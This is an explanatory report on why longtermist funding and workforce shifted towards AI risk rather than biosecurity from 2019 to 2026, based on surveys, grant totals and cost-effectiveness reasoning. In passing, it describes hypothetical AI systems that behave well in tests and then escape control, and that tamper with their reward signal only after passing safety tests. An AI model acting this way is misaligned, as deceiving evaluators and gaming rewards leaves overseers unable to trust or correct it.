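# Why AI overtook biosecurity in longtermist priorities after 2020

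## How longtermists set priorities, and what needs explaining

Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future are a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill coined the name in 2017, according to The Conversation's *Longtermism*, and it spread within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to find how individuals can best help the world. Much longtermist work concerns two dangers, catastrophic pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2019 effective altruist funders spent about equally on the two. By 2024 the largest longtermist funder was spending more than five times as much on AI, although the worst pandemic in a century had struck in between.

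The longtermist case for working on either AI or biosecurity starts from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length could still be lived. Reducing the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but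 he saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because extinction also ends all the history that would have followed.

This argument doesn't favour AI over pandemics. Bostrom lists both advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence among the likely sources of existential risk. But the argument does narrow which risks count. The philosopher Toby Ord, who surveyed existential risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, judged in a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, that COVID-19 was not one, despite the damage it did.

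Biosecurity here means work to prevent or withstand catastrophic pandemics, especially engineered ones. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes defences such as sequencing the genetic material in waste water to spot anything growing exponentially, stockpiling protective equipment and sterilising indoor air with ultraviolet light. AI risk work is technical research, policy and field-building meant to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Developers cannot write goals directly into a modern AI system; they adjust it until its behaviour looks right. One worry is that a capable system could behave well in tests, then pursue something else and escape human control. Another is that a few people could use an obedient system to seize power.

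Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest longtermist funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, advises people on careers and ranks the world's problems for them. The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, a recurring survey of people involved in effective altruism.

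### The value of one more dollar

Someone with a dollar to give, or a working life to spend, wants to know how much good that extra input would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks this quantity into three factors, developing a scheme that Coefficient Giving created. Scale is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability (80,000 Hours' word is solvability) is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources already go towards the problem, which matters because a dollar is a larger proportional increase in a small budget than in a big one. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, writes the terms out in words. Multiplied together, they give:

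good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The same equation works for an extra worker in place of an extra dollar. It is true by definition because the middle terms cancel, and it is useful because people can estimate the pieces more easily than the whole. The framework also assumes that returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first, which could be false. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which would mean that every doubling of effort achieves about as much as the one before.

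An invented example shows how the larger risk can be the worse place for the next dollar. Suppose risk A has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and risk B has a 2% chance. The world spends $1 billion a year on A and $50 million on B. Both are slow going, so that doubling the effort on either would remove only 1% of the risk. (That is the figure *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives for a problem where progress is slow; for an easy one it gives 10% to 100%.)

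| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 2% |
| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Cut in that chance from doubling the spending | 0.1 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| Extra $1 million as a share of a doubling | 1/1,000 | 1/50 |
| Cut in that chance from the extra $1 million | 1 in a million | 4 in a million |

The extra million does four times as much good against B as against A, even though B is one fifth the risk. That advantage disappears once spending on B reaches $200 million a year. A would become the better use of the next dollar if a government put $450 million a year into B, or if researchers on A found methods good enough that doubling spending removed 5% of the risk instead of 1%. Neither change would alter the starting chances of catastrophe, which are 10% for A and 2% for B.

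80,000 Hours scores each factor in such comparisons on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a tenfold difference. It has reasonable confidence in a comparison only when the totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference, and treats three points or fewer as a close call. The fourfold advantage in the example comes to about 1.2 points. By that standard, many disputes between AI and biosecurity would be close calls, which reasonable people could settle on other grounds.

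Scores also depend on definitions. A narrowly defined problem tends to score better than a broad one, so malaria beats global health. *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. The two organisations that use the framework most also measure neglectedness differently. 80,000 Hours counts all the people and money directly aimed at a problem, including those from governments, while Coefficient Giving counts only the philanthropic resources a cause already attracts. The difference is large for pandemics. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic funding for prevention at $1 billion, and total spending against worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. New government money would therefore make biosecurity look less neglected by 80,000 Hours' definition but not by Coefficient Giving's.

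Funders also use more than the formula to decide on grants. Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis "less illuminating" for hard-to-measure goals such as reducing the risk of bioterrorism. For these goals, it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison.

### Four meanings of "priority"

People who say that AI became the top priority may be using different measures: how dangerous AI looks, how high longtermists rank it, how many of them work on it, or how much money it gets.

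Estimated risk is the hardest of these to pin down. In 2020 Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude, and the two estimates differ by less than that. Others doubt that the biological figures have much support. *Exaggerating the risks*, a critical series, questions whether Ord has any positive argument for his separate estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics.

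An estimate of risk can also change because the risk itself changed or because people learned more about it. Ord illustrates both with climate change. Humanity's efforts put emissions on a lower path than before, which reduced the danger. Separately, climate scientists narrowed the likely range of warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming seem less likely.

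Stated rankings are the priorities people report when asked, and they depend on the question. In *EA Survey 2024*, AI tied with global health and poverty as the top cause, while biosecurity was still among the highest rated but had fallen since the previous survey. In an earlier *EA Survey*, with about 3,000 respondents, global poverty, AI and biosecurity all stood apart from the rest. However, respondents can rate every cause highly without having to choose between them. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that at least half of respondents in 2024 wanted significant resources or more for every cause on the list, which is more than any budget could provide. 80,000 Hours currently calls loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics "nearly tied" as the most pressing problems, but problems ranked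 this closely can still receive very unequal funding.

Asking leaders to divide up a budget measures their priorities more directly. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) reports that attendees of a 2020 forum for people who run effective altruist organisations thought AI should ideally get 28% of the movement's money and labour, and biosecurity 9%. It estimates that they were actually getting roughly 13% and 8%. These survey results should be treated with caution because such gatherings are small. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* had 25 respondents from the 2024 forum.

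Funding and people are also distributed differently across causes. 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2019 global health received 44% of the movement's funding, but only 6% of its most engaged members worked on it. Over four times as many of those members worked on AI as on biosecurity, although the two causes received nearly equal funding that year. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the estimate is crude. To combine labour with money, it values a year of anyone's work at $100,000, a figure it says could be off by a factor of ten.

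The four don't move together, partly because of who controls the money. Many of GiveWell's donors give to global health and would not fund the movement's other causes, so their money stays where it is when longtermists change their minds. When a field depends on one large donor, its funding can even fall while the risk rises. Ord argues that nuclear risk rose after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field, and experts had to leave for other careers.

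People choosing where to work consider factors that donors do not. MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, notes that training fellowships give AI safety a much stronger supply of recruits than newer causes have, and that some employers offer technical researchers starting pay of around $1 million a year, including equity. A cause without organisations ready to hire cannot take on many people quickly, however highly everyone ranks it. Personal fit also matters, and 80,000 Hours does not want everyone to work on the top-ranked problem, because an excellent opening on a lower-ranked problem can do more good than a mediocre one on the top-ranked problem.

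A single large grant can also make a cause appear to surge in one year and collapse in the next, even when nobody's view of it has changed. Open Philanthropy made grants unevenly over time, and they often lasted three years or more, so 80,000 Hours averaged the years 2017 to 2019 to get its figure for 2019.

### Two questions and three tests

Explaining the gap between AI and biosecurity means explaining both why AI rose and why biosecurity did not rise with it until 2025. These are separate questions because Coefficient Giving can increase funding for both. Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and Coefficient Giving expects its work with them to grow. For a funder with a fixed budget, the two might be one question, since every extra dollar for AI would have to come from somewhere else.

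The biosecurity half is more surprising, because a warning that comes true would normally attract money, and 80,000 Hours was writing about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, six years before one arrived. Many people in biosecurity expected a familiar cycle in which panic raises funding above its usual level and neglect then lowers it. According to Ord, even the initial increase did not happen in British and American spending on defence against future pandemics.

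An explanation for either half should answer three questions. The first is whether the cause came before the effect. The relevant date is when decision-makers learned of the cause, which may be well after it happened, or before it happened if they expected it. Grants and career changes then take time. A forecast published in March cannot explain a grant agreed in January, but it might explain one that appears in the accounts two years later.

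Some possible causes would have favoured AI over biosecurity, while others would have lifted both. If more people became longtermists, or longtermist donors became richer, both fields could have grown at the same rate, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. Such a cause might help to explain AI's rise, but it makes biosecurity's failure to rise harder to understand. A cause that only held biosecurity back would leave AI's growth unexplained.

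Another test is whether priorities moved back when the proposed cause weakened. If a forecast became less alarming, or lost money was replaced, the effect should have shrunk too. This test needs the most care because some effects outlast their causes. The nuclear experts who changed careers would not all return as soon as a new donor appeared, and a researcher who has spent three years retraining for AI safety is unlikely to go back to virology because one forecast changed. A reversal is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

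## AI and biosecurity before the pandemic

By the time COVID-19 spread, AI already led biosecurity on every measure except spending. More effective altruists worked on AI and rated it a top cause, but donors spent about the same on both. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated the spending and the number of people working on each cause for 2019. The ratings come from Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*. The leaders' figures come from a survey for the 2019 Leaders Forum, an annual meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

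| Measure | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist spending, 2019 | $40 million | $41 million |
| Share of the most engaged members working on it, 2019 | 18% | 4% |
| Share of resources that leaders wanted for it, July 2019 | about 30% | about 9% |
| Place among causes in members' average ratings, 2019 | 3rd | 5th |
| Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 |

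### Money and people

Todd calculated that Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $260 million a year from 2017 to 2019, out of the movement's $416 million a year. He guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to longtermist causes and to the movement itself, and divided that amount among causes based on his impressions. He had not checked the results with the people involved.

The $1 million gap is far smaller than the likely error, and the timing of one grant could have reversed it. In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), Open Philanthropy recommended $16 million over three years for the centre, a pandemic-preparedness think tank. If Todd counted the grant in full, it added about $5 million to biosecurity's yearly average, and AI's average would have been higher if Open Philanthropy had made the grant a year earlier, outside the period he averaged.

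The figures also cover only donors who give explicitly as effective altruists. Todd left out other donors because counting them would have meant including billions of dollars more, some of it for pandemic prevention. AI and biosecurity had equal shares of the movement's money, but biosecurity had far more money from other sources.

The movement's people were much less evenly split between AI and biosecurity. Rethink Charity had asked survey respondents which problems they were working on, and Todd used the answers of those who rated their engagement with effective altruism at five out of five. Respondents could name several problems, so he scaled the shares to add up to 100%. From these shares he estimated that 430 people worked on AI and 96 on biosecurity, but he later noted that the total he had used included people who rated their engagement at four. This hardly affects the shares, because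 he found that the two groups gave very similar answers. A year earlier, Claire Zabel had told a conference of effective altruists in *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)* that few people were interested in biosecurity yet.

Biosecurity therefore had more than four times as much of the movement's money per engaged member as AI. Todd described biosecurity as funding-heavy and AI as balanced. This may be partly because biosecurity already had institutions outside the movement, such as the Johns Hopkins centre, that could spend large grants without hiring effective altruists. If so, the 4% understates how many people the money supported.

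Ord's pre-pandemic estimates put the risk from AI at three times the risk from engineered pandemics. The movement gave the two fields equal money, but AI had four and a half times as many people. Dividing resources in proportion to Ord's estimates would have given AI a larger share of the money and biosecurity a larger share of the people, though this crude standard ignores tractability and other funders.

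### What leaders and members wanted

In July 2019, CEA and 80,000 Hours asked people invited to the Leaders Forum how the movement should divide its resources over the next five years. In the table, the average share for AI is three times that for biosecurity. CEA thought most respondents had probably answered this question very quickly, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Critics objected that these people did not represent the movement. CEA staff had drawn up a long list of possible guests and voted on each name, and the organiser made the final choice. Of the 56 people who received the survey, 33 answered. Six worked at Open Philanthropy and four at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. GiveWell was not among the named employers. By one critic's count, about half of the respondents worked in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. CEA's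 executive director conceded much of this. He described the guests as people CEA staff thought it would be useful to bring together for a few days, and agreed that CEA had pushed longtermism in somewhat underhand ways in the past.

Most of these complaints concern the balance between longtermism and global health. The sample also had a weakness for comparing AI with biosecurity, because one respondent worked at the AI company DeepMind and another at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, while none of the named employers specialised in biosecurity. But two people out of 33 could not have produced a threefold gap by themselves.

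Todd also compared the leaders' answers with the top causes of readers of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and found a similar pattern. This is some evidence that the leaders' views were representative of the movement, though people who disliked its turn towards the long-term future may already have left, leaving the committed members in closer agreement.

The figures from the 2020 Coordination Forum, which had a narrower focus and more staff from longtermist organisations, were 28% for AI and 9% for biosecurity. 80,000 Hours doesn't give the month of the survey, so the leaders may have answered before or after COVID-19 began to spread. The date matters little because the 2019 answers were very similar. Leaders already preferred AI before the pandemic, and if they answered the 2020 survey after it began, it had not changed their minds. In 2020 they were content with biosecurity's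 share of the movement's money and labour but wanted AI's share to more than double.

The wider membership rated AI and biosecurity closer together. In 2019, at least 44% of respondents considered each a top or near-top priority, though global poverty came ahead of both. However, only 4% chose biosecurity as their top cause in 2018 and again in 2019, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. More involved members tended to favour AI more strongly.

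Rethink Charity also made respondents choose a single broad cause. Of those who had called AI a top priority, 85% chose the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic risks, compared with only 55% of those who had called biosecurity a top priority. Many of biosecurity's strongest supporters evidently had other reasons for caring about it, which is unsurprising because biosecurity also prevents ordinary outbreaks. The spread of longtermism might therefore have brought more new supporters to AI than to biosecurity.

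By 2019, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement, and just over half of these had moved towards causes focused on the long-term future. Among those who had switched from global poverty or animal welfare, AI was the most common new top priority, although most had chosen other causes.

In the first EA Survey after COVID-19 appeared, the share of respondents who called biosecurity the top cause rose from 4% to 6%. AI still had a higher average rating, about level with research on how to prioritise causes and behind only global poverty. AI's rating had been rising since 2015, well before the pandemic, but Rethink Priorities warns that a change in who answered the survey could have produced this trend without anyone changing their mind.

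### How Open Philanthropy came to favour AI

Open Philanthropy initially ranked biosecurity above AI. In June 2014, Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* listed the risks he would work on if he had to choose that day, with biosecurity first, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) second and AI third. Biosecurity combined a credible present danger, especially from influenza, with a more speculative one from future biotechnology. The American government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation active in the field. He thought a new philanthropist might be able to influence the much larger government budget.

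Berger was inclined to defer on AI to the majority of researchers, who seemed unworried about powerful autonomous systems. He guessed that AI would get less money than the other two causes. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work, disagreed in a note to the same article. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify preparing for advanced AI even if the preparations were unlikely to make a difference.

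Early in 2015, Open Philanthropy called biosecurity "our top priority". It considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on its list, with the possible exception of AI. Biosecurity also had the practical advantage of being a large and complicated field with many governments and organisations to work with, and Open Philanthropy thought it the best place for a full-time specialist. Open Philanthropy also expected most of the promising opportunities to remain unfunded, despite the attention the West African Ebola outbreak was bringing to the field.

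AI risk was a much smaller field than biosecurity. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had recently held a conference on AI, and Open Philanthropy concluded from an open letter published afterwards that many experts took the risks seriously. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to research. Open Philanthropy now considered the cause more promising but could not tell how much useful work Musk's money would leave for others to fund.

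In the spring of 2016, Karnofsky raised AI to a major priority for the year in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016). One programme officer would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would give it much of their own time, leaving them less time to investigate other causes. He set no spending target for AI. For biosecurity, where another programme officer was about to start, he hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants.

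A week later, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defended the choice on importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, defining it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He argued that people could misuse it, or that a system could cause a global catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think such an accident was likely overall, but he considered the possible damage great enough to outweigh the low probability.

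Karnofsky explained where the 10% came from in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A survey of leading AI researchers had produced a similar figure, but he gave it little weight because he suspected they had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah (Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic). With a few others, they listed the main things people could do and AI could not. The list was not obviously long, and no item on it clearly required decades of work. Karnofsky wrote that he could have assigned a much lower probability if the list had been longer and more varied.

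He acknowledged that this was thin support for a major decision. The three advisers were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and were not a representative sample of the field. Outsiders could not check most of the discussions. He also worried that the movement had become an echo chamber that reinforced his view of AI's importance.

It was somewhat clearer than in 2015 how neglected the risks from AI were. Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, a new non-profit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale who was focused on the risks. Few people working on them had much experience in mainstream AI research.

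His main reservation had been tractability. He had thought that transformative AI would use methods too different from current ones for early technical work to be useful. That objection is weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He had also learned of problems that researchers could start on immediately. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward signal might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and might do so only after becoming capable enough to pass its safety tests. Even if early research on such problems failed, it could train people who would be useful later.

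The forecast affected both importance and tractability, so much of the argument depended on it. Karnofsky wrote that without a meaningful chance of transformative AI within 20 years, he would still have funded work on AI risk but given it lower priority. Any later evidence that AI was arriving sooner would therefore strengthen a case Open Philanthropy had already accepted.

Karnofsky thought few other developments that could reshape the world were much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years, and he named pandemics as the main exception. AI stood out for him because its best and worst outcomes were so far apart, so the case for prioritizing it did not require pandemics to be unlikely. Open Philanthropy made AI a higher priority without lowering its opinion of biosecurity, and it increased its work on both.

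In September 2016, Karnofsky put AI risk first among the three subjects in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post on Open Philanthropy's blog. He wrote that his views on these subjects had changed "fairly dramatically" over several years and had contributed to a significant shift in the organisation's approach.

The 2016 plan also helps explain why spending on AI and biosecurity was still equal in 2019. Few AI organisations were ready to receive large grants, and Karnofsky expected that it might be a long time before Open Philanthropy could recommend much money for the field. He was mostly committing senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Some of the growth in AI spending after 2020 may therefore be a delayed result of the 2016 decision rather than of newer events.

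The main things left to change after 2020 were funding and, with it, the size of the gap between the two fields. Todd's figures give a rough idea of how far spending would have moved if donors had simply followed the leaders' preferences. If the movement's total resources and the value of its labour had stayed at his 2019 estimates, and funding alone had shifted to match the shares leaders preferred in 2020, AI would have received about $140 million a year and biosecurity $49 million. That ratio of nearly three to one is much smaller than the gap at Open Philanthropy by 2024.

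## How far AI pulled ahead from 2020 to 2026

By 2024, spending was no longer split evenly between AI and biosecurity. Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI that year, and the ratio has stayed near that level since. Members' opinions changed less than spending did, and in the first years after COVID-19 they shifted towards biosecurity as well as AI.

### Members' ratings

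Biosecurity's average rating rose sharply between the 2020 and 2022 rounds of the *EA Survey*. In 2022 about 3,000 people rated each cause on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority, and half rated biosecurity a near-top priority. When Rethink Priorities compared how often the same person rated one cause above another, counting a tie as half, AI and biosecurity were about even.

Rethink Priorities thinks the pandemic may explain biosecurity's rise. But several other causes gained over the same two years, and AI continued its earlier climb, so the movement may simply have been promoting existential risks as a group. Respondents answered the survey in November and December 2022, as FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major longtermist donor, went bankrupt and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The survey came too early to show much effect of either event.

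In the 2024 survey of around 1,850 respondents, 35% called AI a top priority and 15% said the same of biosecurity. AI's average rating had risen since 2022, while biosecurity's had fallen. But another 47% called biosecurity a near-top priority, so 62% gave it one of the two highest ratings, compared with about 70% for AI. AI's lead was mainly in the share of respondents who called it a top priority, and it had already led on that measure in 2022.

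Rethink Priorities' reports on the two surveys conflict on some of the other causes. Nuclear security rises steeply from 2020 to 2022 in the first report, but peaks in 2020 and then declines in the second. The second account looks less reliable because it lists the war in Ukraine among the likely reasons for the 2020 peak, and Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. The reports don't conflict on biosecurity.

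In a smaller survey in the winter of 2023–24, Rethink Priorities asked about 600 people to divide up the movement's resources instead of rating each cause. On average, they gave 23% to AI and 16% to all other existential risks combined. For AI to get more than five times as much as biosecurity, biosecurity would have to get only about 4 of those 16 points, a small share for the cause that members rated highest among the other risks. The average member therefore probably wanted a narrower gap than the one in Coefficient Giving's grants.

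### Money

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's own totals from 2024 onwards. The table shows them alongside Todd's estimates for 2019.

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | AI ÷ biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, all effective altruist donors | $40 million | $41 million | 1.0 |
| 2024, Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
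| 2025, Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026, Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion (expected for the full year) | over $150 million (by early September) | roughly 4.4 to 6.7 |

The range for 2026 is wide because the two figures cover different periods. If biosecurity received nothing after early September, the ratio would be about 6.7. If its grants continued at the same pace, they would reach about $225 million by the end of the year, and the ratio would be about 4.4. Both published figures are minimums, so the true ratio could fall somewhat outside the range.

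The gap therefore opened between 2019 and 2024, and the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding has not clearly risen since. In 2025, biosecurity funding grew slightly faster than AI funding, by 117% against 109%. In dollars, the gap grew from $138 million in 2024 to $286 million in 2025, and it will probably exceed $750 million in 2026.

A few large grants could noticeably shift the 2026 ratio. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will research how to make AI systems do what people intend. That grant is about as large as everything the biosecurity team had committed in 2026 by then. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The yearly totals are commitments, so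 they include money that recipients will spend in later years.

The AI totals are described as covering technical safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy, so the ratio for all its AI work may be higher.

The 2019 figures are less comparable because they cover more donors. From those figures to the 2024 totals, AI funding grew by a factor of 4.2, while biosecurity funding fell by about a quarter. On a logarithmic scale, AI's growth accounts for roughly four fifths of the change in the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding. The apparent fall in biosecurity funding may be partly due to the 2024 totals leaving out other funders' grants in both fields.

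#### From 2020 to 2023

Open Philanthropy's published grants give a rough idea of its AI funding in between. In 2022, they included at least $72 million for potential risks from advanced AI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the 2023 figure at about $46 million. The drop may only reflect the timing of multi-year grants, such as the five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021.

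Observers in 2022 had little reason to expect how much AI funding would grow. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the yearly amounts and found growth of about $9 million a year, though the line explained only 40% of the variation. Extended to 2025, the line gives $105 million, less than a third of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving later reported.

However, the published grant data are too incomplete to date the jump to a single year. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $63.6 million for AI safety, while Coefficient Giving reports $168 million. The first figure is lower because it uses a narrower definition and because the public database omits some grants and lists others late. Dividing it by the $30 million for biosecurity gives a ratio of only about two, but this compares a partial count of AI grants with a complete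 count of biosecurity grants. Counts from the database for 2022 and 2023 have the same problem, so the real AI totals for those years could be much higher.

Biosecurity funding is harder to trace year by year, but its lifetime total provides a check. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. That total cannot include all of 2026, because the three most recent years add up to $245 million, which would leave less for all earlier years than the $16 million grant to Johns Hopkins in 2017. If the total runs to the end of 2024 or 2025, the programme gave roughly $20 million to $30 million a year from 2016 to 2023. By that standard, the $30 million given in 2024 was ordinary, and the programme had neither grown after the pandemic nor collapsed.

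A 2025 tally of Open Philanthropy's grants by cause supports this. It shows more money going to AI than in roughly the previous five years, and about the same amount going to other longtermist areas. Its compiler concluded that the extra AI money was either new or had come from causes outside longtermism. One reader found this hard to square with the decline of several organisations that study other catastrophes, including ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster. The compiler explained that the tally covered only Open Philanthropy, so these organisations may have lost funding from other donors. The tally is least reliable for 2025, because the database may have been missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks.

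Open Philanthropy was growing quickly enough to expand AI funding without cutting biosecurity. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported recommending over $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2023 and plans for 2024* reported an annual figure above $750 million. Total giving therefore rose by about $350 million in two years, more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on AI in 2024. An overall shortage of money cannot explain why biosecurity funding stayed level, though managers could still have preferred to spend the new money elsewhere.

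Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the urgency behind the recent expansion. First, transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which it presents as a reason to speed up work on AI in particular. Second, it expects new philanthropists to enter its fields and wants organisations to be ready for their money. Hiring and planning take time, so a grant now is worth more to an organisation than the same grant in two years. This second reason applies to every cause, and Coefficient Giving is also increasing its spending on global health and farm animal welfare. Preparing for new donors would tend to raise funding for AI and biosecurity together, which fits the steady ratio between them since 2024.

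Coefficient Giving says the main limit on this growth is now its staff's time, not money. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. At this speed, it can change the balance between causes in months, whereas the 2016 decision to favour AI took years to show up in its spending.

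### People

The equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers were in AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The technical side had been growing by 21% a year.

The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each from its website. Several readers criticised the result. One, an academic in technical safety, thought it missed many people who do relevant research outside organisations that call themselves AI safety groups. Another, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, guessed that only about a quarter of the work there concerned transformative AI, though the author had counted 25 people. The technical list also includes Apart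 Research twice. The academic expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which would make 1,100 too low.

Biosecurity has far fewer specialists. Chris Bakerlee, who makes biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* that about 160 people worldwide work full-time on reducing existential risk from biology. About ten people work full-time on the danger from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in normal life. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* repeats the figure of 160 and adds that perhaps fewer than 30 of them work on layered physical defences, such as respirators and air filters.

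Bakerlee's definition is narrow. Many more people work on ordinary disease outbreaks, and 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* says relatively few people in that wider field concentrate on catastrophic or engineered pandemics. The AI count is broader because it includes institutes that mostly study AI's present effects. The counts of 1,100 and 160 give about seven AI specialists for every biosecurity specialist. If only technical AI researchers are included, the ratio falls below four to one.

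It is unclear how much the gap in people has grown. Todd's estimates for 2019 gave a ratio of 4.5 people working on AI to each person working on biosecurity. But his figure of 430 people on AI is higher than the field analysis's figure of 400 for 2022, even though the field grew in those three years, so the two methods evidently count different people. AI's lead in people was large before the pandemic and has probably grown since, but by much less than its lead in money.

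In 2019, spending per person working in each field was about $93,000 for AI and $427,000 for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants came to roughly $320,000 per person for AI and $410,000 for biosecurity. The comparison is crude because the 2019 figures cover more donors and the headcounts use different definitions. Even so, biosecurity's large advantage in funding per person had mostly disappeared by 2025, because AI funding had grown faster than the number of people working on AI.

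### Cotra's case for switching to biosecurity

In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra recommended that some people leave AI for biosecurity, even though she considered AI much the greater danger. In *Ajeya's Quick takes* (Cotra, 2025), she put existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%. She worked at Open Philanthropy, though not on biosecurity, and said she was partly relying on others for the size of the biological risk. She was addressing generalists, people who are good at running organisations, doing conceptual research or getting projects finished.

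Cotra's reasons were neglectedness and tractability. Far fewer people worked on biosecurity, and it had many practical projects, such as stockpiling protective equipment, that could remove a large part of the problem. She thought such projects were much rarer in AI, especially outside technical safety research.

She did not calculate how much more tractable than AI biosecurity had to be, but the framework 80,000 Hours uses makes this possible. Suppose that each doubling of a field's workforce removes a fixed share of the risk it works on. With 1,100 people in AI and 160 in biosecurity, one more person increases the workforce by a proportion about seven times as large in biosecurity as in AI. The table shows how much more tractable biosecurity must be for an extra person to do as much good there as in AI.

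| AI risk and biological risk | AI risk ÷ biological risk | Tractability advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 3% | 6.7 | none |
| 25% and 2% | 12.5 | 1.8 times |
| 30% and 1% | 30 | 4.4 times |

At one end of Cotra's ranges, neglectedness alone is enough to put biosecurity ahead of AI. At the other end, biosecurity comes out ahead only if doubling its workforce would remove more than four times as large a share of the risk as doubling the AI workforce would. That is demanding but not absurd, because 80,000 Hours' estimates of tractability differ by a factor of ten or more between easy and slow-moving problems. The result also depends on headcounts that could easily be wrong by half.

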